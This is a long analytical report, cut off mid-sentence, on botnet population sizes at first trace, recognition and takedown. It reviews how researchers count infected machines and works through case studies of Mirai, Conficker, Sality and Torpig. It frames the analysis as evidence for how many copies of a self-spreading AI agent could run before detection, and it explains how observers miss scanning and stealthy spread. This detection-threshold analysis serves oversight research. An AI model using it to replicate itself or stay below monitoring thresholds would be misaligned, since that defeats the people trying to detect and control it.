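# Botnet sizes at discovery and takedown as evidence on detection thresholds

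## Botnets and the moments at which their size can be taken

A botnet is a network of internet-connected devices that one operator controls remotely through malware, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each device is a bot, and a botnet includes all the bots under one operator or one control system. Bots have included office computers, phones, home routers, security cameras and TV boxes. Botnets range in size from a few thousand devices to millions. In June 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre announced that it and the police had taken offline a botnet of at least 17 million devices (NCSC, 2026).

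Botnets are one of the few cases in which software has multiplied across other people's machines, against their interests, and left records that researchers could study later. The size a botnet reaches before anyone notices it is therefore relevant to any automated population that copies itself. There is little else to use as a comparison when estimating how many copies of a self-spreading AI agent could be running before someone noticed.

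### How operators recruit machines

A worm is malware that copies itself to other machines without a person's help. Conficker, which spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008, is a well-known example. Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that appeared in 2016, also spread by itself. Every bot scanned for new devices by sending connection requests to random internet addresses and looking for devices that accepted Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed the next steps from the source code. When a device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and the password to a server, which triggered a separate program to log in and install the malware. The new bot then started scanning as well.

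Other routes depend on the owner opening an email attachment, following a link, or installing wanted software that has malware bundled with it. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) lists pirated games and films, free VPN services that hide the real terms in the small print, and mobile apps whose developers took money to include a proxy company's code.

The owner may also buy the device already infected. BADBOX 2.0 was a botnet of TV boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and similar products. According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025), criminals either loaded the malware before the sale or had the device download it during set-up. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported on a similar network, XCPE. Google's investigators concluded that the manufacturer was responsible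 for its malware.

These routes leave very different amounts of evidence. A scanning bot sends traffic to thousands of strangers, some of whom keep logs. A TV box that is already infected when sold can add to the botnet without contacting any strangers.

### Control and use

In the simplest arrangement, the bots take their instructions from a control server. One server can handle many bots. The Dutch network ran its 17 million devices from 200 servers, an average of 85,000 per server. Whoever seizes the servers cuts off the operator, and *XG-BoT* (2022), a paper on botnet detection, gives this single point of failure as the motive for building botnets without a centre. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and exchanges instructions with them. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes a hybrid design in which some bots listen for connections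 and act as servers for the rest.

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that started in 2003, lasted until 31 August 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to the lack of a central server. The security company CrowdStrike cut the infected machines off from the operator by tampering with their lists of peers.

Operators use bots for whatever makes money. In a flood attack, thousands of bots send traffic to one target until it stops working. Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks* (2026) describes four botnets, totalling more than three million devices, that their operators rented to other criminals. Bots can also send spam, install further malware or click on advertisements that no person sees. Clicking on such advertisements was a main business of BADBOX 2.0. Google's *We’re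 taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that this botnet had compromised over 10 million devices.

Some botnet operators rent out their bots as residential proxies, which are home internet connections that paying customers route their traffic through so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Many owners don't know their connection is being used this way, though some agree to it. The FBI gives the example of a criminal with a stolen bank login who picks a proxy in the victim's city so that the bank is less likely to flag the visit.

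### What outsiders can observe

Botnet operators do not publish membership figures, so everyone else has to estimate size from indirect evidence. One source is the network telescope, which records traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses. Aben's *Conficker Conflicker Confnicker* lists the sources of this traffic as scanning, misconfigured machines, and replies from the victims of attacks that used forged return addresses. The telescope in the Mirai study covered 4.7 million addresses and received packets from about 269,000 senders in an average minute, so a new botnet has to stand out against a lot of background traffic.

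A telescope does not reply to connection requests, so it records each request but not what the sender would have done next. A honeypot is a decoy machine that does reply, and researchers leave it open to attack so that they can study the attacker. Antonakakis and colleagues disguised their honeypots as poorly protected household devices. In about four months, 54,000 addresses tried to connect, and the attackers left behind 141 different versions of the Mirai program.

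Defenders can also count bots by redirecting them to a server the defenders run, called a sinkhole. In late 2008, after a hosting company's control servers for the spam botnet Srizbi went offline, the security firm FireEye registered the web addresses that the bots would try next. The bots then reported to FireEye instead of their operator, so FireEye could notify internet providers that had infected customers. This lasted about two weeks, until the money for registrations ran short, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011).

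An antivirus program that detects a malicious file on a machine can notify its maker, which can add up the detections. The total leaves out machines where the program is not running. Conficker's second version, for example, switched off a preset list of popular antivirus products, and the BADBOX 2.0 devices ran a form of Android without Google's security protections.

Lastly, victims' complaints can reveal a botnet. The Rendon Group recounts that Microsoft received a growing number of calls about Conficker from companies and individuals in the last days of 2008. But people complain only when they notice harm, and the owner of a TV box that relays strangers' traffic may not notice any.

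### Four moments, several sizes

One might ask how large a botnet is at four moments in its history. First infection is when the malware starts running on its first victim, on a date that often only the operator knows. First trace is when the botnet first leaves a mark in data that someone is recording, whether or not anybody reads it. Recognition is when an observer identifies the botnet as a distinct network. Takedown is when police, companies or courts disrupt it.

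Researchers usually find a botnet's first trace in hindsight. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* explains that the public learned of Mirai at the end of August 2016, although recorded data show it started on 1 August. Researchers could tell Mirai's early probes from other scanning by a quirk in its code, which became public only at the end of September.

A botnet's size may be given as a live population or a cumulative count. The live population is the number of bots active at one moment. The cumulative count is the number of distinct bots or addresses observers have seen over a period, and it keeps rising even while the botnet shrinks. In this report, size at first trace and size at recognition are live populations. Size at takedown is the figure reported with the disruption, which may be of either kind.

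Heron, an invented botnet, spreads among home routers. On day 12 a network telescope logs some of its probes, and nobody looks at them. On day 45 an analyst finds the same unfamiliar program in three honeypots and names it. Heron peaks at 150,000 live bots around day 200, then declines as people replace their routers. On day 400 the police seize its control servers and announce that they have shut down a botnet of 640,000 devices.

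| Moment | Day | Live population | Distinct bots since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First infection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First trace | 12 | 400 | 420 |
| Recognition | 45 | 30,000 | 38,000 |
| Takedown | 400 | 60,000 | 640,000 |

Heron had 30,000 live bots when somebody first recognised it. Taking the figure in the police announcement as the size Heron reached unnoticed would overestimate that size by a factor of 21. A reader with only the telescope data might estimate 400, which is 75 times too low, and neither source gives the peak size.

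Real figures diverge even more. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports just over 15,000 machines infected with Sality in its account of the takedown. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) cites Europol figures of up to one million machines at the peak and more than 11 million internet addresses to date. Kapko reported the addresses as 11 million devices, but internet providers reassign addresses, so one machine can appear as several. None of these numbers is Sality's size at recognition. Police were already working against Sality in 2017, so it was recognized at least nine years before the takedown.

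### What a detection threshold is

The chance that a botnet has been recognised rises with its size, because more bots give more people more occasions to notice something. Let D(N) be the probability that some observer has recognised a botnet by the time its live population reaches N. The detection threshold is the size at which recognition becomes likely, for instance where D passes one half, given how the botnet behaves and who is watching. Individual botnets can be recognised above or below this threshold. Heron was recognised at 30,000 bots, but another botnet with the same habits might have gone unrecognised until 80,000 or been noticed by an alert analyst at 5,000.

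Telescopes show how size, behaviour and observers combine, because for them part of the calculation is exact. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, start from a machine that picks its targets at random. If a telescope covers a fraction p of all internet addresses, the chance that at least one of n probes lands in it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A very large telescope, with one address in every 256, has a chance of just under 4 percent of receiving at least one of ten probes. With a hundred bots sending ten probes each, a thousand in total, the size of the botnet raises the chance to 98 percent. The bots' behaviour also affects n, the number of probes. A bot that scans ten addresses a second will reach this telescope within 26 seconds on average, while a botnet whose bots never scan has n = 0 at any size.

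In the formula, p depends on the observers, and it has been falling because unused addresses have become valuable and their owners have put them to use. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*, found that two major telescopes had shrunk by 34 and 96 percent in ten years. The one that shrank most belongs to Merit Network, an American organisation. It had 4.7 million addresses when it recorded Mirai in 2016 and 476,000 in April 2025. A thousand random probes therefore had about two chances in three of reaching it in 2016, and about one in ten in 2025. Few other telescopes are available to fill the gap. Ismail, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, cite a survey that found 28 telescope projects, of which perhaps 18 were still active.

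These are the probabilities of leaving a trace, but a trace alone is not enough for recognition. As Moore and colleagues point out, a single packet may come from a misconfigured machine, so an observer often needs many packets from one source to see a meaningful pattern. Someone must then examine the pattern and report it. The NCSC learned of the Dutch botnet of 17 million devices because a security researcher reported it.

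## How infected machines are counted and why the counts differ

The Heron example gave exact live populations because Heron is invented. Anyone counting a real botnet has to infer its live population from the traffic or records its bots leave behind, and most of these distinguish bots only by internet address. But address churn, the reassignment of addresses by internet providers, can make a single bot look like dozens. The devices in a household or office also usually share one public address, so several bots can look like one.

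Researchers have known about both problems for years but mostly count addresses anyway, because they have no better method. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) found 14 papers since 2004 that estimated the size of a botnet. Thirteen of them counted the distinct addresses seen in a fixed period. The most common period was 24 hours, although many providers reassign addresses more often than that.

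### What address churn does to a count

Suppose a botnet has 100,000 infected machines that are always online, no machine joins or leaves, and each gets a new address every two days. In a 30-day month, each machine changes address 15 times, so it uses 16 addresses, including the one it started with. An observer who logs every address will have 1.6 million by the end of the month.

More generally, a machine that keeps each address for d days uses, on average,

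1 + T/d

addresses in an observation period of T days. Böck and colleagues' derivation starts from a single address. An address that lasts d days will appear in the log if the provider assigned it at any time from d days before the period began until the period ended. Some of these addresses overlap with the period only briefly, at one edge or the other, and the average overlap is dT/(d + T) days. Dividing T by this average gives the number of addresses it takes to cover one machine for the whole period, which is 1 + T/d.

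For the 100,000 machines above, the count depends heavily on how long the observer keeps counting:

| Counting period | Addresses per machine | Addresses counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.02 | 102,000 |
| 1 day | 1.5 | 150,000 |
| 1 week | 4.5 | 450,000 |
| 30 days | 16 | 1.6 million |
| 1 year | 183.5 | about 18 million |

The figure for a year is too high for a real network, because a provider has a limited stock of addresses and would start giving infected customers addresses already in the log. Still, an address total in the millions is weak evidence of millions of machines, including the total of 19 million addresses linked to the proxy network 911 S5.

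Shared addresses, by contrast, lower the count. If the same 100,000 machines sat in groups of four, each group behind one router, they would occupy only 25,000 addresses at a time. A one-hour count would then be about a quarter of the true number, while a 30-day count would reach 400,000, four times the true number. Address counts can therefore err in either direction. They tend to be too low over short periods, when sharing has the larger effect, and too high over long ones, when churn does.

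### Torpig, a botnet counted two ways

Researchers can rarely check an address count against a better one. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was able to in January 2009, when it took over Torpig, a botnet that stole banking logins and other passwords from Windows machines. Torpig's bots found their control server by computing a new domain name each week from the date. The operators had not registered the domains for the coming weeks, so the researchers registered them and pointed them to a sinkhole. They held the botnet for ten days, until the operators sent out a new version of the malware that computed different domain names.

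Every message from a bot included an identifier, which the malware usually derived from the model and serial number of the machine's hard disk, so the sinkhole logged a fairly permanent label next to each address. In 2,079 cases one identifier came with conflicting details, such as two versions of Windows, so the researchers combined the identifier with those details to separate the machines. They also removed 114 visitors that appeared to be other people studying Torpig, which left 182,800 infected machines. In the same ten days the sinkhole had received messages from 1,247,642 addresses, an average of 6.8 per machine, with one machine using 694.

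The error varied widely by country. Germany had about twice as many addresses as the United States (325,816 to 158,209) but fewer than half as many infected machines when counted by identifier (24,413 to 54,627). German bots averaged 13 addresses each in ten days, compared with the 11 that the formula gives for machines that change address daily. This fits the 2018 data that Böck and colleagues later studied, in which two-thirds of address assignments at Deutsche Telekom lasted 24 hours.

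Counts of Torpig's bots by identifier and by IP address nearly agreed over short periods. The bots connected every 20 minutes, and few changed address within an hour, so the hourly number of identifiers was only 1.3 percent below the hourly number of addresses. Over a day, the two counts differed by 36.5 percent. The median live population was about 49,000, much smaller than the ten-day total of 182,800, partly because people switch their computers off and partly because about 49,000 of the machines became infected during those ten days.

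Infected machines also commonly shared public addresses. Nearly four in five sat behind a router, proxy or firewall. On one set of private networks, the researchers found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 public addresses, more than three per address.

A sinkhole receives messages only from bots that try a domain name its operators control. Torpig was unusually easy to count this way because almost every bot tried the same domain name in the same week, and the researchers owned it. Later versions of Conficker computed 50,000 domain names a day, and registering all of them would have cost between 91 and 183 million dollars a year at the prices of the time.

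Most sinkholes also lack a reliable identifier. When CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency response team, took over the domain names of a botnet called Virut, an average of 270,000 addresses a day contacted its sinkhole, and it treated this as a good estimate of the botnet's size. Krebs on Security quotes CERT Polska's much higher count for the whole of 2012, which was more than 890,000 infected addresses in Poland alone, even though Poland ranked only 19th for Virut infections. The security company Symantec estimated that the botnet had 300,000 machines worldwide.

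### Correcting for churn

Address churn follows patterns, so researchers can partly correct for it. Böck and colleagues group the logged addresses by provider, look up how long each provider's customers usually keep an address, and divide the count by the number of addresses one machine would be expected to use. The data on address lifetimes come from RIPE Atlas, a network of more than 10,000 small measuring devices hosted by volunteers around the world.

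The same devices provided a test because each has a permanent number, so the true count is known. Over 28 days, counting addresses gave 5.12 times the number of devices. The corrected estimate was 9 percent too low. A rival method, which takes the largest number of addresses active at once at each provider and adds these up, was only 3 percent too low.

These devices are almost always switched on, but bots often are not, so the researchers simulated an observer who detects each device in only 30 percent of hours. Over one day, the rival method now found 42 percent of the devices, while the corrected estimate was still only 5 percent too low.

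The correction undercounts short-lived infections because it assumes that every machine is present for the whole period. It cannot distinguish seven machines infected for one day each, on successive days, from one machine that changes its address daily for a week, and it counts one machine in both cases. Its estimate is therefore closer to the average live population than to the number of machines ever infected. It also does not correct for shared addresses, and Böck and colleagues know of no way to do so unless the bots carry identifiers.

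### Counting scanners at a telescope

A network telescope usually receives no bot identifier, so researchers tend to count the scanning addresses that appear within an hour, as the Mirai study did. The window has to be short enough that few bots change address but long enough for every active bot to hit the telescope at least once. In an hour, a large telescope easily picks up bots that scan ten random addresses a second, but it misses some slower ones.

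In February 2011 the operator of Sality had the bots search the internet for servers that handle phone calls. Dainotti, King and colleagues, in *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, counted the addresses that probed a telescope of nearly 17 million addresses during the scan:

| Period | Addresses seen |
|---|---|
| Busiest five minutes | 21,829 |
| Busiest hour | 160,264 |
| All 12 days | 2,954,108 |

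Each scanning address reached, on average, only about seven of the telescope's addresses in the 12 days. A bot that held its address for one day and sent the telescope seven probes would appear in at most seven of that day's 24 hourly counts. The figure for the busiest hour is therefore probably well below the number of bots taking part at the time, while the 12-day figure is inflated by churn. The 12-day figure is 18 times the hourly one, and the telescope data alone cannot narrow that range much.

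### Crawling a peer-to-peer network

Researchers can crawl a peer-to-peer botnet with a program that poses as a bot, asks other bots for addresses from their peer lists, and repeats this with each address it receives. A crawl's main error is that it misses machines that aren't on these lists. In many botnets, the lists contain only machines that anyone on the internet can contact directly, which excludes most computers behind a home router or a company firewall.

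Symantec ran an early crawl of Sality for about two days and collected some 12,000 addresses. Since most computers are not directly reachable, its analyst multiplied the count by ten to estimate a minimum of about 100,000 infected machines. The analyst guessed the factor of ten, with no official statistics to base it on.

In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues later measured how much a crawl misses. They added a machine called a sensor to the bots' peer lists and waited for bots to contact it. A bot behind a router cannot accept connections from unknown machines, but it can connect to them, so it will show up at a sensor. The researchers ran crawls and sensors over the same 24 hours in November 2012. Sality then consisted of two separate networks, versions 3 and 4. The table also includes Zeus, which stole banking credentials, and the largest network of ZeroAccess, which installed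 other malware.

| Botnet | Addresses found by crawl | Addresses found by sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 41 |
| Sality version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 | 45 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess | 350,436 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

The ratio is low for ZeroAccess because its bots did not filter their peer lists, so the lists also included machines behind routers. Sality's bots listed only reachable machines and gave out one address per request. Multiplying Symantec's crawl count by 41 instead of ten would have given almost half a million addresses. The number of machines would be somewhat lower, since the sensor figures include a day of churn. Zeus bots did have identifiers, and Rossow and colleagues found that the number of identifiers recorded by the sensor levelled off towards 140,000 by the end of a day, while the number of addresses kept rising.

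Crawls can also overcount. Storm was a spam botnet that appeared in January 2007, and press reports that year put it at up to 50 million machines. Its first version ran on Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, so a count of all participants included ordinary users. Other parties deliberately filled the network with false entries, in some cases to disrupt Storm. The bots' identifiers were little help, because a bug made the malware generate them incorrectly. Symantec estimated Sality at about 100,000 computers and described this as close to the size of Storm. If that is right, the highest press figure was about 500 times too large.

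### Records on seized servers

Sometimes police obtain the operators' own list of bots. Operators have to tell bots apart to control them, so these lists usually contain some identifier besides the address. The lists also cover long periods. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that passes infection data to network owners, received parts of the Qakbot operators' database from the FBI. The data covered over 700,000 infections between July 2019 and August 2023. This count is cumulative, so it includes machines that their owners had cleaned or thrown away long before the police acted.

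Even a good list of infections may give several different counts. The Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) describes records from Dutch police on StealC, a program that steals passwords. The records run from July 2025 to June 2026 and contain 352,906 computer names, 384,781 hardware identifiers and 364,057 addresses. Two computers can have the same name, and a hardware identifier can change, so none of these figures is certain to equal the number of infected machines.

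The counts are still within 9 percent of each other, which is surprising because a year of churn could have multiplied the addresses many times over. Churn inflates a count only when the same bots keep reporting. The likely explanation is that a password stealer can send what it has found in one visit and not report again, so the machine never appears under a second address.

### The dispute over Conficker's size

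Estimates of Conficker's size in the first months of 2009 ranged from about 200,000 to nearly 9 million. Most of the disagreement arose because organisations were counting different things.

SRI International, a research institute in California, logged a cumulative total of 4.7 million addresses for version A of the Conficker worm and 6.7 million for version B. It estimated the active populations at under 1 million and under 3 million machines, respectively. That is more than 4.7 addresses per active machine for version A and more than two for version B. Churn accounts for some of the difference, and machines that people had already cleaned account for some of the rest. The Conficker Working Group, the coalition of companies and researchers that fought the worm, reported 4.6 million, which was also a count of addresses.

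Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 200,652 participants in Conficker's peer-to-peer network in 24 hours. Versions A and B had no such network, and Rossow and colleagues describe the one in version C as a backup channel. Kaspersky's count therefore could not include machines that still ran the older versions.

The highest estimate, 8.9 million, came from the Finnish security company F-Secure, which used a different method from the others. When a copy of the worm contacted one of the web addresses it had computed, its request included a running count of the machines that copy had infected. F-Secure registered some of those web addresses, read the counters and added them up. An advantage of this method is that it counts victims even if they share an IP address with other victims or never contact F-Secure.

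But the counters record infections, which can outnumber infected machines. If an office cleaned a computer and another copy of the worm reinfected it, two counters would include it. A computer would stay in the sum even if its owner cleaned it for good the next day. A counter could be added twice if its bot reported from two addresses. The estimate also depended on a number that the worm's author had programmed, with no outside check.

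SRI's active populations are the best of these figures for estimating how many machines Conficker controlled at one time. Together they put an upper limit of 4 million on versions A and B. F-Secure's total could be roughly right as a number of infections and still be more than double the number of machines active at one time.

### Sality's numbers in 2026

The Sality figures quoted earlier were all published within days of the takedown on 31 August 2026, but they also measure different things. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives no size for the botnet.

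| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15,000 machines | CrowdStrike | Infected machines the operator could send malware to at the time of the takedown |
| Up to 1 million machines | Europol | Infected machines at the botnet's peak, date not given |
| More than 11 million addresses | Europol | Every address linked to Sality to date |
| More than 11 million devices | Kapko | Europol's addresses, reported as devices |

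Europol put Sality's peak at "up to one million" machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* changed this to over one million. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* correctly explained that Europol's two figures describe the botnet's historical reach, not the number of computers under its control when the operation began.

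The 11 million addresses are weak evidence of how many machines Sality had. Sality ran for 23 years, and by the formula above, 100,000 machines that changed address every two days would produce that many addresses in a little over seven months.

Europol's peak of one million is harder to judge because it comes without a date or a method. It is close to the roughly 1,008,000 addresses that Rossow and colleagues logged with two Sality sensors on one day in November 2012, though this may be a coincidence. If Europol's figure is also a daily count of addresses, applying the ratio of identifiers to addresses seen in Torpig would reduce it to roughly 650,000 to 750,000 machines. Correcting for machines that share an address would then raise the estimate by an unknown amount.

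CrowdStrike's 15,000 is the only figure that refers to the time of the takedown, but the company does not explain how it counted. It notes that most infected machines sit behind firewalls or routers and can't be contacted directly, so if the 15,000 came from a crawl, the true number might be dozens of times higher. If it came from machines that the bots contacted, it should be nearly complete, because each Sality bot checks its peers every 40 minutes. According to CrowdStrike, all the infected machines now report to its sinkholes, so a more reliable count should be possible.

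### A rule for reading published sizes

The meaning of a published botnet size depends on what was counted, over what period, and whether the method could detect bots behind routers. A count of identifiers or addresses within about an hour is an estimate of the live population, though the address count will be too low if bots share addresses or report too rarely. A total of addresses over several days or more is normally an upper limit, and 1 + T/d indicates roughly how far above the live population it lies. A crawl of a network whose peer lists leave out unreachable machines gives a lower limit. A total from an operator's database is a cumulative count, however good the identifiers are. If the publisher states neither the unit nor the period, the figure should not be compared with that of any other botnet.

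The NCSC's figure of 17 million for the Dutch botnet of 2026 could represent very different numbers of devices, depending on what was counted. If it is a count of device identifiers on the control servers, then 17 million devices belonged to the botnet at one time or another. If it is a count of addresses over a month, and the devices changed address every two days, just over one million devices would have produced the same number.

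## Networks that spread by scanning: Conficker and Mirai

Network telescopes can record a botnet from very early on if it spreads by scanning. Conficker and Mirai both spread this way, and researchers have detailed records of each one's first day, which give its size at first trace. Press reports and security alerts give the date of recognition. Analysts recognised Conficker within about a day of its first recorded probe, while Mirai went a month before anyone reported it.

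### The wait for a first probe

The telescope formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n, depends on the number of probes, and a scan rate turns it into a waiting time. A bot that sends r probes a second sends rt probes in t seconds, and each random probe misses a telescope that covers a share p of all addresses with probability 1 − p. The chance of at least one hit within t seconds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(rt)

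On average the first hit takes 1/p probes, which is a wait of 1/(rp) seconds.

The telescope in the Mirai study covered 4.7 million of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, or one in 914. Antonakakis and colleagues counted an address as scanning if it sent at least an estimated five probes a second. A bot probing at that rate takes about three minutes on average to reach the telescope. Half of such bots reach it within about two minutes, and 95 percent within nine. Mirai's code skipped some 340 million addresses, so the rest received slightly more probes, which reduces the average wait to 2.8 minutes.

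The wait depends heavily on the size of the telescope. Moore and colleagues tabulated it for a worm that sends ten probes a second. At five a second, the waits are twice as long:

| Telescope | Addresses | Average wait for one bot | Wait for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Diego, in 2008 | 16.8 million | 51 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| Merit Network in 2016 | 4.7 million | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
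| Merit Network in April 2025 | 476,000 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| A mid-sized company's unused block | 65,536 | 3.6 hours | 11 hours |
| A small office's unused block | 256 | 39 days | 116 days |
| A single address | 1 | 27 years | 82 years |

These waits are for one bot. With a hundred bots scanning at the same rate, each wait is a hundredth as long.

### How large a scanning botnet is at its first trace

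While the first probe is on its way, the botnet may be growing. Moore and colleagues' model of worm growth makes it possible to work out how many bots exist by the time it arrives. Suppose V devices on the internet are vulnerable. There are 2^32 addresses, so a random probe finds one of these devices with probability V/2^32, and the worm sends 2^32/V probes on average for each new victim. A telescope with m addresses receives a share m/2^32 of those probes. Multiplying the two gives the number of probes that reach the telescope per new victim:

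m/V

The scan rate has cancelled out. A slower worm hits the telescope less often, but it also grows more slowly, by the same factor.

If 300,000 devices were vulnerable to Mirai, Merit's telescope would have received about 16 probes for every new bot. The real number was probably higher, because a Mirai bot also had to guess the password of each device it found, and many guesses must have failed.

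A large telescope records a randomly scanning worm when the worm has one or two bots. A telescope with only 65,536 addresses would receive its first probe when the worm had five or six. These numbers are almost the same whether the worm eventually infects 300,000 devices or someone stops it at 3,000. For worms of this kind, the size when a telescope first records the worm depends mainly on the telescope and does not help predict the size when someone recognizes it.

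### Mirai's first day

Merit's telescope had been running for years when Mirai appeared, and the study uses its records from 18 July 2016 onwards. On 1 August, a single server at an American hosting company scanned from 01:42 to 03:59 UTC. The botnet itself appeared at 04:37. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning, and the botnet grew to 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

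The count for the first minute is probably too low. At five probes a second, only 28 percent of bots would reach the telescope within 60 seconds. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, derived a correction for this delay. For the first interval, it divides the count by the chance that a given bot reaches the telescope, which raises 834 to about 3,000. If the bots scanned faster than five probes a second, the true number was closer to 834. After ten minutes, 96 percent of the bots would have reached the telescope, so the count of 11,000 needs little correction.

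Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai an initial doubling time of 75 minutes and compare it with two earlier Windows worms, Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). Twenty hours contain 16 periods of 75 minutes, and 16 doublings turn one device into 65,536. The figure thus matches the average growth from a single device to 64,500 over the 20 hours. The actual growth was very uneven:

| Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
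|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 to minute 10 | 834 to 11,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| Minute 10 to hour 20 | 11,000 to 64,500 | 7.8 hours |
| Whole period, from one device | 1 to 64,500 | 75 minutes |

A worm that starts from one device and finds each victim by chance does not grow this quickly. Most likely, the two-hour scan from the hosting company had already found thousands of vulnerable devices, which the operator then infected in quick succession. If so, only the slower growth after that came from the bots' own scanning. Estimating the botnet's early size from the 75-minute doubling time would give one or two devices after ten minutes, when there were already 11,000.

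### The fingerprint in Mirai's probes

Mirai's probes were easy to tell from other traffic by their sequence numbers. A request to open a connection carries a 32-bit sequence number, which the sender normally chooses at random. Mirai's bots set it to the target's address instead, so they could scan quickly without keeping a list of the addresses they had tried. A device that answers sends back the sequence number plus one, and a bot could recognize replies to its own probes by comparing that number with the address the reply came from.

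In ordinary traffic, one packet in 4.3 billion would match this pattern by accident. The telescope received 370 billion packets during the study, so about 86 should have matched, but the researchers found 116.2 billion. Before Mirai, only three addresses had sent matching packets. Two of them had sent five packets in total, and the third belonged to Team Cymru, a security company that regularly scans the internet.

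The matching packets came from 55.4 million addresses over the seven months, although the live population peaked at about 600,000. Most of the difference is due to infected devices changing addresses.

A second check suggests that the telescope missed few of Mirai's bots. When the botnet attacked Krebs on Security on 21 September, the company protecting the site kept a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses. The telescope also recorded Mirai scans from 96.4 percent of them. Churn may have inflated this overlap, because an unrelated attacker's address could later have passed to an infected device.

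### The month before anyone reported Mirai

The first public report of Mirai that Antonakakis and colleagues found dates from 31 August, 30 days after the first probe. The live population that day was probably between the 64,500 of the first night and the 200,000 to 300,000 of September. Mirai made headlines only in mid-September, for its attacks on well-known targets.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Devices scanning |
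|---|---|---|
| 1 August, 01:42 UTC | One rented server starts to scan | 0 |
| 1 August, 04:47 UTC | The botnet is ten minutes old | 11,000 |
| 2 August, 00:37 UTC | The botnet is 20 hours old | 64,500 |
| 31 August | First public report | Probably 64,500 to 300,000 |
| Mid-September | Headlines | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November | Peak, after a variant exploits a flaw in home routers | 600,000 |

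Plenty of evidence of Mirai appeared during that month. On the first day, its probes grew to match the volume of all other Telnet scanning at the telescope, so even an analyst who didn't know the fingerprint could have seen the traffic double. On 7 August somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus products. People uploaded 24 different versions before the end of September.

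An analyst who saw the rise in Telnet scanning could easily have attributed it to BASHLITE, an older malware family that already broke into the same kinds of devices by trying default passwords. The devices' owners also had little reason to check them for malware.

Domain lookup records seem to contain another early trace. When a bot contacts a control server by name, its internet provider looks the name up and may keep a record. Antonakakis and colleagues found that someone had looked up a domain belonging to one group of Mirai control servers on 1 August, the day Mirai appeared. The first captured program that used this group's servers dates from 24 October, 84 days later. On the face of it, defenders could have found the group 12 weeks earlier.

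The lookup on 1 August may have had nothing to do with Mirai, which weakens it as evidence. The study's lookup records begin on that date, so somebody may already have been using the domain before then. The servers belonged to a rival of the original botnet, and the original operators did not release the source code that rivals built on until 30 September. The original Mirai did not use domain names for its control servers until mid-September. At least 17 percent of Mirai's domains had belonged to someone else and expired before the operators registered them.

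### Conficker's first night

Security researchers had about a month's warning of Conficker. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows and noted that someone could use the flaw to build a worm. According to The Rendon Group, a group of botnet specialists happened to be holding its annual meeting near Washington that day, and its members agreed to watch for such a worm. Criminals were already using the flaw. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran write in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that Chinese hackers had reportedly been charging $37.80 for a tool that exploited it.

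CAIDA, the research group that runs the network telescope at the University of California, San Diego, reports the telescope's measurements in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*. The telescope began recording scans for the vulnerable Windows service on the day the fix came out. At first, between 1,000 and 2,000 addresses an hour were scanning for the service, and the number never rose above 3,222 before 21 November. It began to climb steeply early that day and reached 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC.

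CAIDA puts the first probe from an infected machine at 01:44:46 UTC on 21 November, the afternoon of 20 November in California. That time is uncertain because the analysts' filter for separating Conficker from other scanning was so strict that it removed 80 percent of the traffic, including much that must have come from the worm.

Many accounts say that about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing the telescope on 20 November and 115,000 by nine the next morning. *How security experts defended against Conficker*, a long extract from Jim Giles's 2009 article in New Scientist, gives both figures. The Rendon Group also quotes them, but wrongly attributes the telescope to SRI. The 115,000 matches CAIDA's count for 17:00 UTC, which is nine in the morning in California. Most or all of the 3,000 came from older malware and other scanners that were already active before Conficker.

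This matters for the doubling time. Going from 3,000 to 115,000 takes 5.3 doublings, and over 15 hours that is one every 2.9 hours. But if the 3,000 were not infected with Conficker, the worm started from a much smaller number and doubled more often. Subtracting the background leaves about 112,000 Conficker machines at the end, and the doubling time then depends on how many there were at 01:45 UTC:

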